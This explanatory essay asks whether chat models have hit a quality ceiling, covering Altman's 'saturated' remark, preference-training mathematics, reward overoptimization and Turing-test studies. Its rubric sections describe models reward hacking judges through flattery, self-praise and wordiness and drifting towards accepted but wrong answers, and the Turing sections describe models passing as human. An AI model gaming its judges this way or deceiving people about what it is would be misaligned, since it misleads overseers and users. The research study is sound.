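# Is human conversation a ceiling for language models, and how can saturating progress be recognised?

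## The claim that chat has stopped improving, and four things it could mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, which are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, its maker OpenAI and competitors such as Anthropic and Google have repeatedly replaced the models behind their chatbots. People disagree about whether ordinary conversation still improves with each new model. In August 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that models had "already saturated the chat use case" and predicted that they would not get much better at it.

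### What Altman said

Altman made the remark at a dinner in San Francisco a week after OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model. The company had invited ten reporters to question him and two other executives on the record. Axios' *Sam Altman* (2025) has the fullest version of what he said. Altman rejected the view that progress was hitting a wall and said that models were "still getting better at a rapid rate". He found it interesting that they had nonetheless saturated chat, where they were "not gonna get much better". After a gap, the quotation ends with "The Turing test has passed." The mathematician Alan Turing proposed that test in 1950. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

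CNBC's *Sam Altman on GPT-6* (2025) reports the same prediction but ends it with "And maybe they're going to get worse." The exact order of the sentences is uncertain because neither outlet printed an unbroken transcript, and the restaurant was so loud that Platformer's reporter had to rely on handwritten notes for *My dinner with Altman*.

The prediction makes sense only as a claim about chat, because Altman had just said the opposite about models in general. Quoted alone, it sounds like a claim about all language models, and some of the coverage missed the distinction. *Sam Altman Is Already Talking About GPT-6* (Crouse, 2025) reported the remark under a heading that applied the word "saturated" to the whole AI industry.

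Altman expected ChatGPT's memory to improve. CNBC reported that he wanted it to retain a user's preferences, routines and quirks and to adapt to them. He also told the reporters that scientists were finding they could finally do real research with GPT-5. He later told the economist Tyler Cowen, in Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, that GPT-3 had given a first glimmer of something like passing the Turing test and that GPT-5 gave a first glimmer of AI doing new science, though only in "very tiny things". In *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman shifts focus to GPT-6*, The Decoder inferred a link between the remark and agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks on their own and need not be any better at small talk.

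None of these accounts reports Altman giving a measurement to support the claim. He also had a motive to talk about the future, since the GPT-5 launch had angered many users. Tangermann's *After Disastrous GPT-5, Sam Altman Pivots to Hyping Up GPT-6* interprets his comments as an attempt to redirect the story. But Altman also conceded a limit in the product that OpenAI's consumer business depends on, which would be odd if his only aim was promotion.

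### How developers train a chat model and how people compare two of them

Developers build a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model processes an enormous amount of text, mostly written by people, and adjusts its internal numbers to predict the next word better. The resulting model can continue almost any passage but does not reliably answer questions. The later stages are called post-training. An important part of post-training is preference training, in which people compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they like better. The developer uses those choices to make the model more likely to give the kind of answers people preferred.

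Testers mostly use two methods to find out whether a new model is better than an old one. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, such as the share of mathematics problems a model solves. A blind pairwise comparison suits requests that have no single correct answer. A judge sees two answers to the same prompt, without knowing which model wrote which, and picks the better one or calls a tie. A model's win rate is the share of comparisons it wins, leaving out ties. If judges compare two models 100 times, call 20 ties and prefer the newer model in 44 of the other 80, its win rate is 44/80, or 55%. A win rate of 50% means that judges show no overall preference.

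### Why Marcus and Newport saw a plateau

Other observers drew a broader conclusion from GPT-5 than Altman did. Within days of the launch, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued in *GPT-5* that the model confirmed his long-standing criticism of language models. He pointed out that GPT-3 had gone far beyond GPT-2, and GPT-4 far beyond GPT-3, while GPT-5 barely improved on Grok 4, a competitor's model from the month before, and scored below it on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. He added that GPT-5 still broke the rules of chess and that images made with it still got the parts of objects wrong.

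Marcus attributed these failures to weak generalisation, meaning that language models do well only on problems that resemble their training material. He cited as support a new study from Arizona State University, in which step-by-step reasoning broke down once problems departed from the training examples. He acknowledged that GPT-5 might be a "moderate quantitative improvement".

In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport traced the slowdown to how companies train their models. He argued that the leaps to GPT-3 and GPT-4 came from pretraining larger models on more text. At some point after GPT-4 this approach began to produce smaller gains, and from about autumn 2024 companies focused on post-training, which refines an existing model for particular kinds of task. Newport compared the change to tuning a car one already owns after failing to build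 a faster one. Benchmark scores kept rising, he argued, but the gains were narrower and mattered less in practice. The evidence for this last claim is thin, since it rests largely on Marcus's impression that he did not hear many companies describe the models of 2025 as much more useful than those of 2024.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied early on, in *AI #133*, that a botched rollout had given many people the wrong impression of a very good model and that progress remained rapid. Later results outside chat support him. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1*, the OpenAI model of that name ranked first of 146 models on an index that combines many benchmarks when it was released in November 2025, and now ranks 70th of 247. It scores 151 points, and the best model scores 173. On ARC-AGI-2, the benchmark that Marcus had cited, GPT-5.1 scores 18% and the best model 96%.

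Those figures show that models in general did not stop improving in the summer of 2025. They are weaker evidence against Newport's view, since he expected benchmark scores to keep rising but doubted that this would help ordinary users. They also don't contradict Altman's remark, because a model can become far better at abstract puzzles without anyone noticing a difference when they ask it for a recipe.

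### Four readings of the claim

The claim that chat has stopped improving could mean that human text and human ratings set a ceiling on the model itself. Pretraining pushes a model towards what people have written, and preference training pushes it towards what people like, so it might become as good as the people it learns from but no better. Chat would then level off permanently, and larger models would not help as long as developers trained them in the same way. Altman did not claim this, and his hope that models would do new science suggests the opposite view, since a new discovery is by definition not in existing text.

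His mention of the Turing test suggests a different reading, that models already converse as well as a person. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) took a similar line three months later, saying that daily life carried on much as before after AI had passed the popular version of the test. Models may have reached parity with people, but parity need not be a ceiling, because they could go on to do better. Whether they have reached it also depends on which person they are compared with. Matching a stranger in a few minutes of small talk is much easier than matching an experienced doctor who is questioning a patient. And a machine can pass for a person while giving poor answers, because people give poor answers too.

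A third possibility is that the requests themselves limit how good an answer can be. If someone wants a synonym for "happy" or a polite note to a landlord, current answers may already be so good that a more capable model couldn't improve on them. Altman said something similar in December 2025, when he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz (2025), in *I Spoke With Sam Altman*, that the main thing consumers wanted was "not more IQ", though businesses still wanted more. But he added that OpenAI was aiming for a model "that everybody likes much better". Both statements can be true if the improvement comes from outside the single exchange. For example, a chatbot can write a better note to the landlord if it remembers last month's quarrel about the heating. So even if this explanation is right, it applies only to answers to isolated prompts.

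The last possibility is that better answers exist but the tests or judgments used to compare models miss them. The model may then still be improving after its scores have stopped rising. Test designers use Altman's word in this narrower sense. A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score near the highest attainable mark and their scores no longer show which of them is better. Epoch AI built its combined index partly to keep models comparable over periods in which single benchmarks saturate. In its safety report on the August update of GPT-5.6, OpenAI explained that it had introduced a harder set of test conversations because the earlier ones had become "relatively saturated". Those tests concern harmful content, not the general quality of conversation, but a set of easy chat prompts can saturate in the same way.

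None of the four explains Altman's aside that chat might get worse. A ceiling would keep chat from improving, not make it worse. Altman gave a different explanation in January 2026, when a participant at a developer event raised complaints about GPT-5.2's prose. Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* reported that he admitted the fault and blamed priorities. Futurism's *Regression to Mean* quotes him more fully as saying that the company had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that he hoped later versions would be "much better" at writing than the older GPT-4.5. Writing is only one part of chat, but OpenAI evidently sees room to improve on its earlier best there, which is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of the August remark.

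### An everyday request and a hard one

Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft, and two models both answer about six minutes. A competent cook would say much the same, so the models match a person on this question and have almost no room to improve. A judge would be right to call the comparison a tie. The tie doesn't show whether human text limits what a model can do, because the best answer is already in many cookbooks and a far more capable model would repeat it.

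Suppose a programmer pastes in several thousand lines of code from an online shop that loses one order in every few hundred, and asks why. One model correctly replies that two parts of the program sometimes write to the same record at the same moment. Another wrongly blames a slow network connection, but its reply reads just as well. This is also chat, since a person types a question and reads a reply, and there is a lot of room for better answers. Whether the successful model has reached parity with people depends on which people it is compared with, because most could not answer at all, while an experienced programmer might find the fault in a day. A judge who reads both replies without running the code has little evidence of which is correct, and may well choose the smoother prose. The correct reply doesn't settle whether training on human material limits the model, since people have described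 similar faults many times. Finding a fault that experts had searched for and missed would be better evidence.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) described a similar contrast from his own experience. He found the models of late 2025 only "incrementally better" than their predecessors, but the small gain was enough to make much harder coding problems feasible. That is one practitioner's impression, but it fits the example, where the same increment can matter a great deal for the lost orders and not at all for the egg.

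A calculation with invented figures shows what this does to a blind vote. Let 90% of requests be everyday ones, on which judges split evenly between an old and a new model, and let 10% be hard ones, on which the new model wins 80% of the time when judges can check the answers. If every comparison is decisive, the overall win rate of the new model is

0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 0.53, or 53%.

If judges can check only half of the hard answers and guess on the rest, the win rate on hard requests drops to 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.65, and the overall figure becomes

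0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.515, or 51.5%.

The two models are about equally good on nine requests in ten, but there is a large improvement on the tenth, harder kind. A reader who sees only the final number might reasonably conclude that the models are about equally good overall. A tester could find the improvement only by counting the hard requests separately and giving the judges a way to check the answers.

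## Does learning from people limit a model to human quality?

The idea that human text puts a ceiling on the model itself starts from how pretraining scores predictions. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the writer actually used. Suppose 70% of writers complete a certain sentence with a common mistake and 30% complete it correctly. A model that matches those percentages has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives the correct word 90% and the mistake 10% has an average penalty of 1.64. Training therefore pushes the model to make the mistake as often as people do.

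Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, turned this into a proof. They imagined k experts and a stream of questions, with a randomly chosen expert answering each one. A model that minimises its penalty then matches the average of the experts:

f(y | x) = [f₁(y | x) + f₂(y | x) + … + fₖ(y | x)] / k,

where fᵢ(y | x) is the probability that expert i gives answer y to question x. The quality of the answers averages in the same way. If three experts score 50, 60 and 70 points, the model scores 60. An average can never exceed its largest member, so the model never beats the best expert. The proof already grants the model unlimited data and unlimited flexibility, so making it larger would not help.

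The proof is correct, but it applies only to a model that copies the mix of experts and answers by drawing at random from that copy. Chatbots differ from such a model in several ways, some of them very important.

### Predicting a text can be harder than writing it

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting human text can demand more ability than producing it. In an example like his, a writer picks the prime numbers 53 and 61, multiplies them and types "3233 = 53 × 61". A model predicting that line from left to right has to find the factors of 3233 before it sees them. He conceded that language models would not manage this for large primes, but he also gave more ordinary examples. A scientific paper reports results that perhaps nobody could have predicted before the experiment, and an essay may have taken its author days to polish, while the model has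 to predict each word on the spot.

Yudkowsky went on to call the training task "harder than being an actual human". A reader objected in the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that people also have to predict what they will see and hear, and nobody does so perfectly either, so neither task is obviously harder. Yudkowsky replied that he had only meant to rebut the claim that a model cannot become more capable than the text it imitates. The objection does not refute that narrower point. Other commenters doubted that any real model would get close to perfect prediction. Yudkowsky's argument does not imply that one will, only that the training task keeps rewarding improvement beyond human ability.

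A model that was superhuman at predicting human text would still write like a person if it sampled its answers from those predictions. Yudkowsky compared it to an actress who knows someone so well that she can predict their next mistake and make it on stage, although she is more capable than her performance suggests. The limit on what a model can learn may therefore be far above human level while its answers remain ordinary, and a developer who wants better answers has to change how the model chooses them.

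### How independent errors cancel

Suppose five writers each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 0.346 + 0.259 + 0.078 = 0.683, or 68%.

With 25 writers, the majority is right about 85% of the time. This works only because the writers make different mistakes. If they all copied their answers from an encyclopedia that is right 60% of the time, the majority would also be right 60% of the time. And if most writers believe the same myth, a vote is worse than asking one writer at random, because the majority answer is always the myth.

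Lowering a language model's temperature setting works like taking a majority vote among the people who wrote its training text. At temperature τ, the program raises each of the model's probabilities to the power 1/τ and rescales them to add up to one. If a model gives the right answer 60% of the time and one wrong answer 40% of the time at temperature 1, it will be right 69% of the time at 0.5 and 98% of the time at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the model stops choosing at random and always gives its most probable answer, so the proof of the ceiling on its quality no longer applies.

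Zhang and colleagues tested in 2024 whether language models could play chess better than the people they learned from. They trained three small models on human games from the website Lichess, limited to players with skill ratings of up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively. The models received each game as a string of characters, with no board or rules. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish, and lost any game in which it failed to produce a legal move within five attempts. At a temperature of 0.001, which makes a model almost always choose its most probable output, the models with limits of 1000 and 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. At temperature 1, they did not surpass the players in their training data.

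Most of the improvement came from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and different players blunder in different ways, so a vote removes many of these mistakes. The model with the 1500 limit did not surpass its players. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were not varied enough, and they measured less variety in the moves. They also warned that removing errors is not evidence that a model can find solutions that human experts cannot.

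They added a small test in language, in which several models answered reading-comprehension questions better at low temperatures. This supports the claim about temperature but doesn't show whether the models beat the people who wrote their training text. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, made that comparison possible by simulating experts who wrote short paragraphs about fictional people and places. They trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on the paragraphs. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts and made independent errors about the rest, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly at temperature zero, but close to 20% at temperature 1. At temperature zero, the model gives the answer it rates most likely. That can be the correct answer even when only a fifth of the experts know it, because the others' errors are spread over many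 different wrong answers.

Voting fails when people share a misconception, as they often do. But Abreu and colleagues found that a model can surpass its sources if people write mostly about what they know. With enough experts, the model could be nearly perfect even if each expert knew only 1% of the facts. The assumption that people write about what they know is closer to real text, since lawyers write more about law than other people do, and it explains how one chatbot can discuss both contract law and cryptography competently. Combining knowledge was harder. When a question needed one fact from each of two experts, a larger model got 34% right, compared with 20% for a simple guessing rule. It got over 60% right when it could write out the intermediate step.

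These were artificial facts in sentences built from templates, so the percentages are a poor guide to how real chatbots perform. But the mechanism should carry over to real factual questions, so a model that imitates people could answer them better than the best individual writer. It helps less with much of conversation, because a vote needs a right answer that many people reach independently. A request for a funny wedding speech has no such answer, and the most common wedding joke is unlikely to be the best one.

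### Keeping the best of several answers

A developer could have the model write several versions of the wedding speech and keep the best. The best of n random answers is better, on average, than a share n/(n+1) of the answers the model would write. That share is 80% for the best of four, 90% for the best of nine, and 99% for the best of 99. A model whose typical speech is only as good as a typical guest's could therefore produce one that few guests could match.

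The method is limited by the number of attempts it needs. Going from the 90% level to the 99% level takes eleven times as many attempts, and if the model would write a brilliant speech once in a million attempts, the developer needs about a million attempts to find it. Someone also has to recognise the best speech, because one picked at random from 99 attempts is no better on average than a single attempt.

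In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far such selection moves a model from its original behaviour. The divergence is zero when two models give every answer with the same probability, and it grows as they differ. For best-of-n selection it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 0.64 for the best of four answers and 5.9 for the best of a thousand.

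### Why preference training can surpass every demonstrator

Preference training builds the selection into the model, so that the chatbot does not have to write a thousand answers for every user. In the common version, the developer first trains a reward model, which is a second model that learns from raters' choices to predict how much they would like an answer. The chat model then learns to give answers with a high predicted reward without moving too far from the model it started as, which developers call the reference model. Formally, training looks for the model π that maximises

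average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how much it costs to move away from it. The exact solution is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) only rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. In other words, ideal preference training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

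The table shows this for an invented case with three possible answers and β = 0.5. The weak answer has a reward of 0 and the ordinary answer a reward of 1. The excellent answer gets a reward of 4 from raters who see how good it is, but only 1 from raters who cannot tell it from the ordinary answer.

| Answer | Reference model | After training, if raters see the difference | After training, if raters cannot tell excellent from ordinary |
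|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 70% | 2% | 24% |
| Ordinary | 29% | 7% | 73% |
| Excellent | 1% | 91% | 3% |

Preference training can take a model past everyone who wrote its training text. People can often recognise what they can't produce, as when a diner can tell which of two soups is better without being able to cook either. If the reference model gives an excellent answer once in a hundred times and raters recognise it, training can raise that to nine times in ten. None of the people who wrote the training text needs to write that well, as long as the reference model occasionally does.

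The last column shows the ceiling that remains on the model. Training still removes many of the weak answers, but the ratio of excellent to ordinary answers stays at 1 to 29. Likewise, when raters miss an error and reward a wrong answer as much as a right one, training does not change the ratio between them. The formula also multiplies the reference model's probabilities, so an answer that the reference model would never give stays at zero. The model is therefore limited by what people can recognise and by what it might already say, rather than by what people write.

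### What happens when training pushes a learned reward too far

The formula assumes that the reward is correct, but a reward model is only an estimate from a limited number of human choices. Gao and colleagues tested what happens when a developer optimises such an estimate harder and harder. Human ratings were too expensive for this, so they let a large reward model stand in for people and called its scores the gold reward. They used its choices to train smaller reward models, and then used those to improve a chat model. The gold reward first rose and then fell, even though the smaller models' scores indicated further improvement. For best-of-n selection the gold reward followed the formula

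R(d) = d × (a − b × d),

where d is the square root of the KL from the original model, and a and b depend on the reward model. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, quality peaks at d = 2.5, and at d = 5 all of the improvement is gone. Reinforcement learning, in which the model itself changes step by step to earn more reward, produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models and more comparisons led to better results, but reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance.

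A reward model overrates some answers, and selecting strongly for high scores favours those answers. Gao and colleagues calculated that simple random noise would slow the improvement but not reverse it, so the fall in quality must have another cause, such as systematic errors that the chat model learns to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in methods that train the chat model directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model.

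*Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (Qian, 2026) describes an extreme example from a small experiment. Qian trained a very small model on a judge model's choices between pairs of short Chinese essays. With 89 pairs, the judge clearly preferred the trained model's writing, but with 240, the model's typical essay shrank to 75 characters, although the prompt asked for about 300. The judge had chosen the shorter essay in 68% of the pairs, and training exaggerated this mild preference for brevity.

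More human choices postpone the decline, but they become less and less useful. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on the improvement that M pairwise comparisons can support:

improvement ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality among possible answers, K is the KL that the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If M is large, going from a thousand comparisons to a million roughly doubles the logarithm and raises the limit by about 41%. The derivation rests on a very simplified picture, in which the quality of each answer is independent of all the others. Still, a law of this form fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons and a large reward model again standing in for people.

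In this picture, more preference data always helps, but collecting a thousand times as much increases the total improvement by less than half. To users, such slow progress could look like a ceiling on the model, which matters for the claim that chat has saturated.

### Rewards that a program can check

In mathematics and programming, developers can do much of the training without raters. A program checks the model's final answer against the known solution, or runs its code against a set of tests, and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. In the earlier example of the online shop that loses orders, a test could place ten thousand orders and count how many arrive. Only the fix that works would pass, even if the plausible one came with a better-written explanation. Because nobody has to judge a solution by reading it, training can reinforce a method that no rater would have thought of or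 even understood. The model still has to find a working solution occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce.

Checks can be wrong too. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that when a checker accepts some incorrect answers, the reward doesn't favour the correct answers among those that pass, so a model can drift towards the incorrect ones. But a developer can often fix a faulty test by adding the case it missed.

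Most conversation has no such test. No program can establish whether a reply to a grieving friend was tactful, or whether an explanation of inflation suited the person who asked. Researchers can count the results of some conversations, such as whether the listener changed their mind, so they can measure persuasion above human level. But a lie can also change someone's mind, so training a model on such a result will not necessarily improve its answers.

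### How far rubrics and model judges lift the limit

Researchers have recently tried to narrow this gap with rubrics. A rubric is a list of criteria for a good answer to a particular prompt, and another language model judges whether an answer meets each of them. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) gives the usual formula:

reward = (sum of the weights of all criteria that apply to the answer) / (sum of all positive weights).

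For a question about a child's fever, the rubric might give 5 points for asking the child's age, 3 points for listing the warning signs that need a doctor, and −4 points for recommending antibiotics without a reason. An answer that asks the age, omits the warning signs and recommends antibiotics without a reason scores (5 − 4)/8, or 0.125. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* describes a reward that a program can check as the special case of a rubric with one criterion, correctness.

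Rubrics can raise the limit because they draw on experts' ability to recognise a good answer. An ordinary rater may not notice that medical advice for a child was given without asking the child's age, but a paediatrician can add that question to the rubric once, and a judge can then check for it in thousands of answers. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for the 5,000 conversations in HealthBench, a medical benchmark. Few developers can afford this, so language models now write many rubrics. The survey warns that poor rubrics can actively mislead training.

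The improvement is real at first. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on medical rubrics, with a weaker model as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they had a stronger model grade the trained model's answers to a hard set of HealthBench questions. The two judges' scores rose together until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. After that it declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with learned rewards.

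A better judge during training helps. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used three stronger models to check the criteria that a model had newly satisfied according to its training judge. With a weak training judge, the share of these criteria that all three rejected grew from 39% to 65% in medicine. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The model trained with the weak judge also peaked early on HealthBench and then lost a quarter of its improvement, while the one trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

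But even a strong judge can only apply the rubric it has. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the medical model before and after it trained with the strong judge. Judges with the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same kind of judges without the rubric preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers had become more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for including something, and less than 9% depended on correctness or on leaving something out. This is hard to avoid, because an expert can list what a good answer should mention but not every way it might mislead or ramble. All of these judges were language models, and neither team compared its trained models with people, so the experiments do not show whether training with rubrics can make a model better at conversation than people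 are.

The tricks models use to exploit a judge in conversation are also harder to detect than those that fool a software test. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and wordiness among these conversational tricks. A reader may mistake any of them for friendliness or thoroughness.

Rubrics can also stop separating good answers from better ones. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *RARE* that this happens to a criterion once every answer satisfies it, so they revise the criteria during training. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that scoring answers one at a time limits how finely a judge can tell them apart, and has the judge compare two answers directly.

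Yang and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. They left out a random part of each rubric at every training step so that the model could not keep relying on the same shortcut. This helped the model keep more of its improvement but barely raised its best score. On the science questions, the score from the stronger judge late in training rose by up to 7 points. In the medical run, the best score at any time during training was 31.5% with half of the criteria left out and 31.2% with the full rubric.

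## What Turing tests show about human-like conversation

The experiments with rubrics did not compare the trained models with people. The Turing test that Altman mentioned does compare models with people, but it measures whether a model can pass for a person, not how good the model's answers are.

### Why 50% counts as a pass

In the simplest kind of Turing test, a judge chats with one partner and then decides whether it was a person or a machine. The result is hard to interpret because it depends on how readily judges answer "person". The cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran a test of this kind in 2023. GPT-4 with its best prompt passed for a person in 49.7% of games, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues report in *Who are you?* (2026). This was well below the rate for real people, whom judges recognised as people in only 66% of games. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 test, also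 with a single partner, GPT-4 reached 54%.

In Turing's three-party version, the judge talks to a person and a machine at once, and the machine's win rate is the share of games in which judges pick it as the person. Because judges must pick exactly one, a judge who tends to believe everyone cannot raise the machine's score. If the machine's messages are indistinguishable from a person's, judges can only guess, and the win rate should be about 50%. Some later writers say that a machine passes if judges identify it no more than about 70% of the time. Wellyanto and colleagues point out that Turing gave the 70% figure as a prediction about the machines of the year 2000, not as a criterion for passing.

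### How GPT-4.5 beat real people

Jones and Bergen released the first results of *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026) in March 2025, five months before Altman's dinner. They recruited 126 psychology students at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the person the judge had to recognise. The judge saw both chats side by side and had up to five minutes to decide which was with the person. A typical conversation had eight messages, none longer than 300 characters.

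Jones and Bergen hypothesised in advance that judges would be unable to tell people from models instructed to play a particular character. They also included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention. If judges had chosen at random, they would also have picked ELIZA as the person in about half of its games. The table shows how often judges picked each program as the person, over 1,023 games.

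| Program | Students | Prolific participants | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both models passed when they had the persona, and GPT-4.5 won significantly more than half of its games in both groups. The students were harder to fool than the Prolific participants, whichever program they faced. Jones and Bergen suggest this was because the students could ask each other about things they had in common, such as current slang or where to have lunch on campus. Even so, most of them picked GPT-4.5 over a fellow student.

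### How much depends on the prompt

The persona prompt told the model to play a young, introverted person who knew internet culture and used slang. Without the persona, the model was still told to convince the judge that it was human, and was given the rules of the game and some recent news. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games with the persona and 36% without it. Since the model was the same, the 37-point difference comes from the instructions. The win rate therefore reflects both the model and its prompt. The persona prompt had already done best in a trial of five prompts and seven models.

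Jones and Bergen argue that the models still deserve their pass, because every program needs instructions and a model without any would identify itself as an AI. Their argument is reasonable if the question is whether a machine can pass for a person at all. The instructions matter more for Altman's claim about chat, because ChatGPT isn't pretending to be a shy teenager when someone asks it for a recipe.

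The persona also makes a model less useful, which helps it win. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen explained that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by showing what they knew. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Verdicts were among the most accurate when the judge chose a partner as the human because that partner did not know something.

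Bergen added that the models could appear human but might be less able to work out how to do so. A Finnish test suggests that newer models can work this out too. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, described their experiment to the model and asked it to write a suitable prompt. Its prompt said to appear credible as an ordinary person, rather than intelligent or helpful. It allowed forgetting details and answering evasively, and ruled out lists and constant friendly agreement. The researchers added only an instruction to match the length of the human's answer. When GPT-5.2 was given this prompt, the judges did no better than chance.

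### Longer conversations and better-informed judges

Jones and Bergen repeated their five-minute test with 205 new Prolific participants and a fixed length of 15 minutes, because five minutes gives judges little time to identify the machine. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59% of its games, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%. As in the shorter test, both language models passed, although judges had nearly three times as many messages to go on.

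GPT-5's 59% is well below the 76% that the older GPT-4.5 achieved with Prolific participants in five-minute tests. The extra time may explain part of the drop, since LLaMa's win rate with Prolific participants also fell, from 65% to 56%. But these results give no sign that a more capable model is better at passing for a person.

The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, but judges asked an average of only about five questions each while also answering another judge's questions. Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Segersven and Henttonen had predicted that the model would fail, because Finnish makes up little of the text that models learn from and everyday Finnish differs markedly from written Finnish. They counted a result as a pass if it did not differ significantly from chance, and passing by that standard is easier in a small test. With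 33 decided verdicts, the judges' true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 68%.

In 23 assessments, the judges cited colloquial language as a sign that a person had written the answer. The colloquial answer usually came from the model, so they were right in 2 of these cases, wrong in 15 and undecided in 6. Their knowledge of Finnish misled them, because they assumed that a machine couldn't write it casually.

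Other tests have been harder for models. *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever* (Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria, 2025) compared a two-minute chat with a single partner to a stricter five-minute test with three parties. In the stricter test, participants had to pass a quiz on the instructions, and both the judge and the human partner earned a bonus if the judge was right. An off-the-shelf model passed the simple test but failed the stricter one. The tests differed in too many ways to tell which change mattered most. The paper also cites a test without a time limit in which judges identified GPT-4 Turbo, an older model, 97% of the time.

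Length alone does not seem to determine how well people distinguish human conversation from generated conversation. In the 15-minute games, the number of messages had no effect on the judges' accuracy. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), in which people tried to tell human group discussions from generated ones, also reports no significant effect of length.

Specialist knowledge may help judges more. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model used the right slang and knew the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Wellyanto and colleagues tested a different kind of expertise, knowing the person being imitated. They built a system from ten years of one researcher's private messages and had 20 of the researcher's friends and colleagues act as judges. The judges picked the real researcher over the system in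 13 of 20 rounds. In 10 further rounds, a friend tried to impersonate the researcher, and the judges picked the system over the friend in 7. Neither result differs reliably from chance, and the game set a topic for each chat to prevent personal questions that would have given the answer away.

### When the text carries a trace and the judge misses it

Rahimov and colleagues object that a machine should never score above 50%, because it cannot be more human than a person. In their view, a higher score means something went wrong with the experiment. Jones and Bergen reply that judges compare each partner with their own idea of how people and machines write. A model can fit a judge's idea of a person better than a real person does, just as some people would seem more typically human than others.

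The reply is convincing, but it also means that GPT-4.5's messages were distinguishable from people's, even though judges did not identify the machine. If the messages had been just like people's, judges would have picked GPT-4.5 as the human half the time, whatever their prejudices. They picked it 73% of the time, so the messages must have differed in some way that judges took as a sign of a person.

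*Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why judges might fail to identify a machine. In a failure of encoding, the texts carry no trace of their source, so no judge could do better than chance. In a failure of readout, the trace is there but the judge misses or misinterprets it. An ordinary Turing test cannot separate the two, because judges do badly in both cases.

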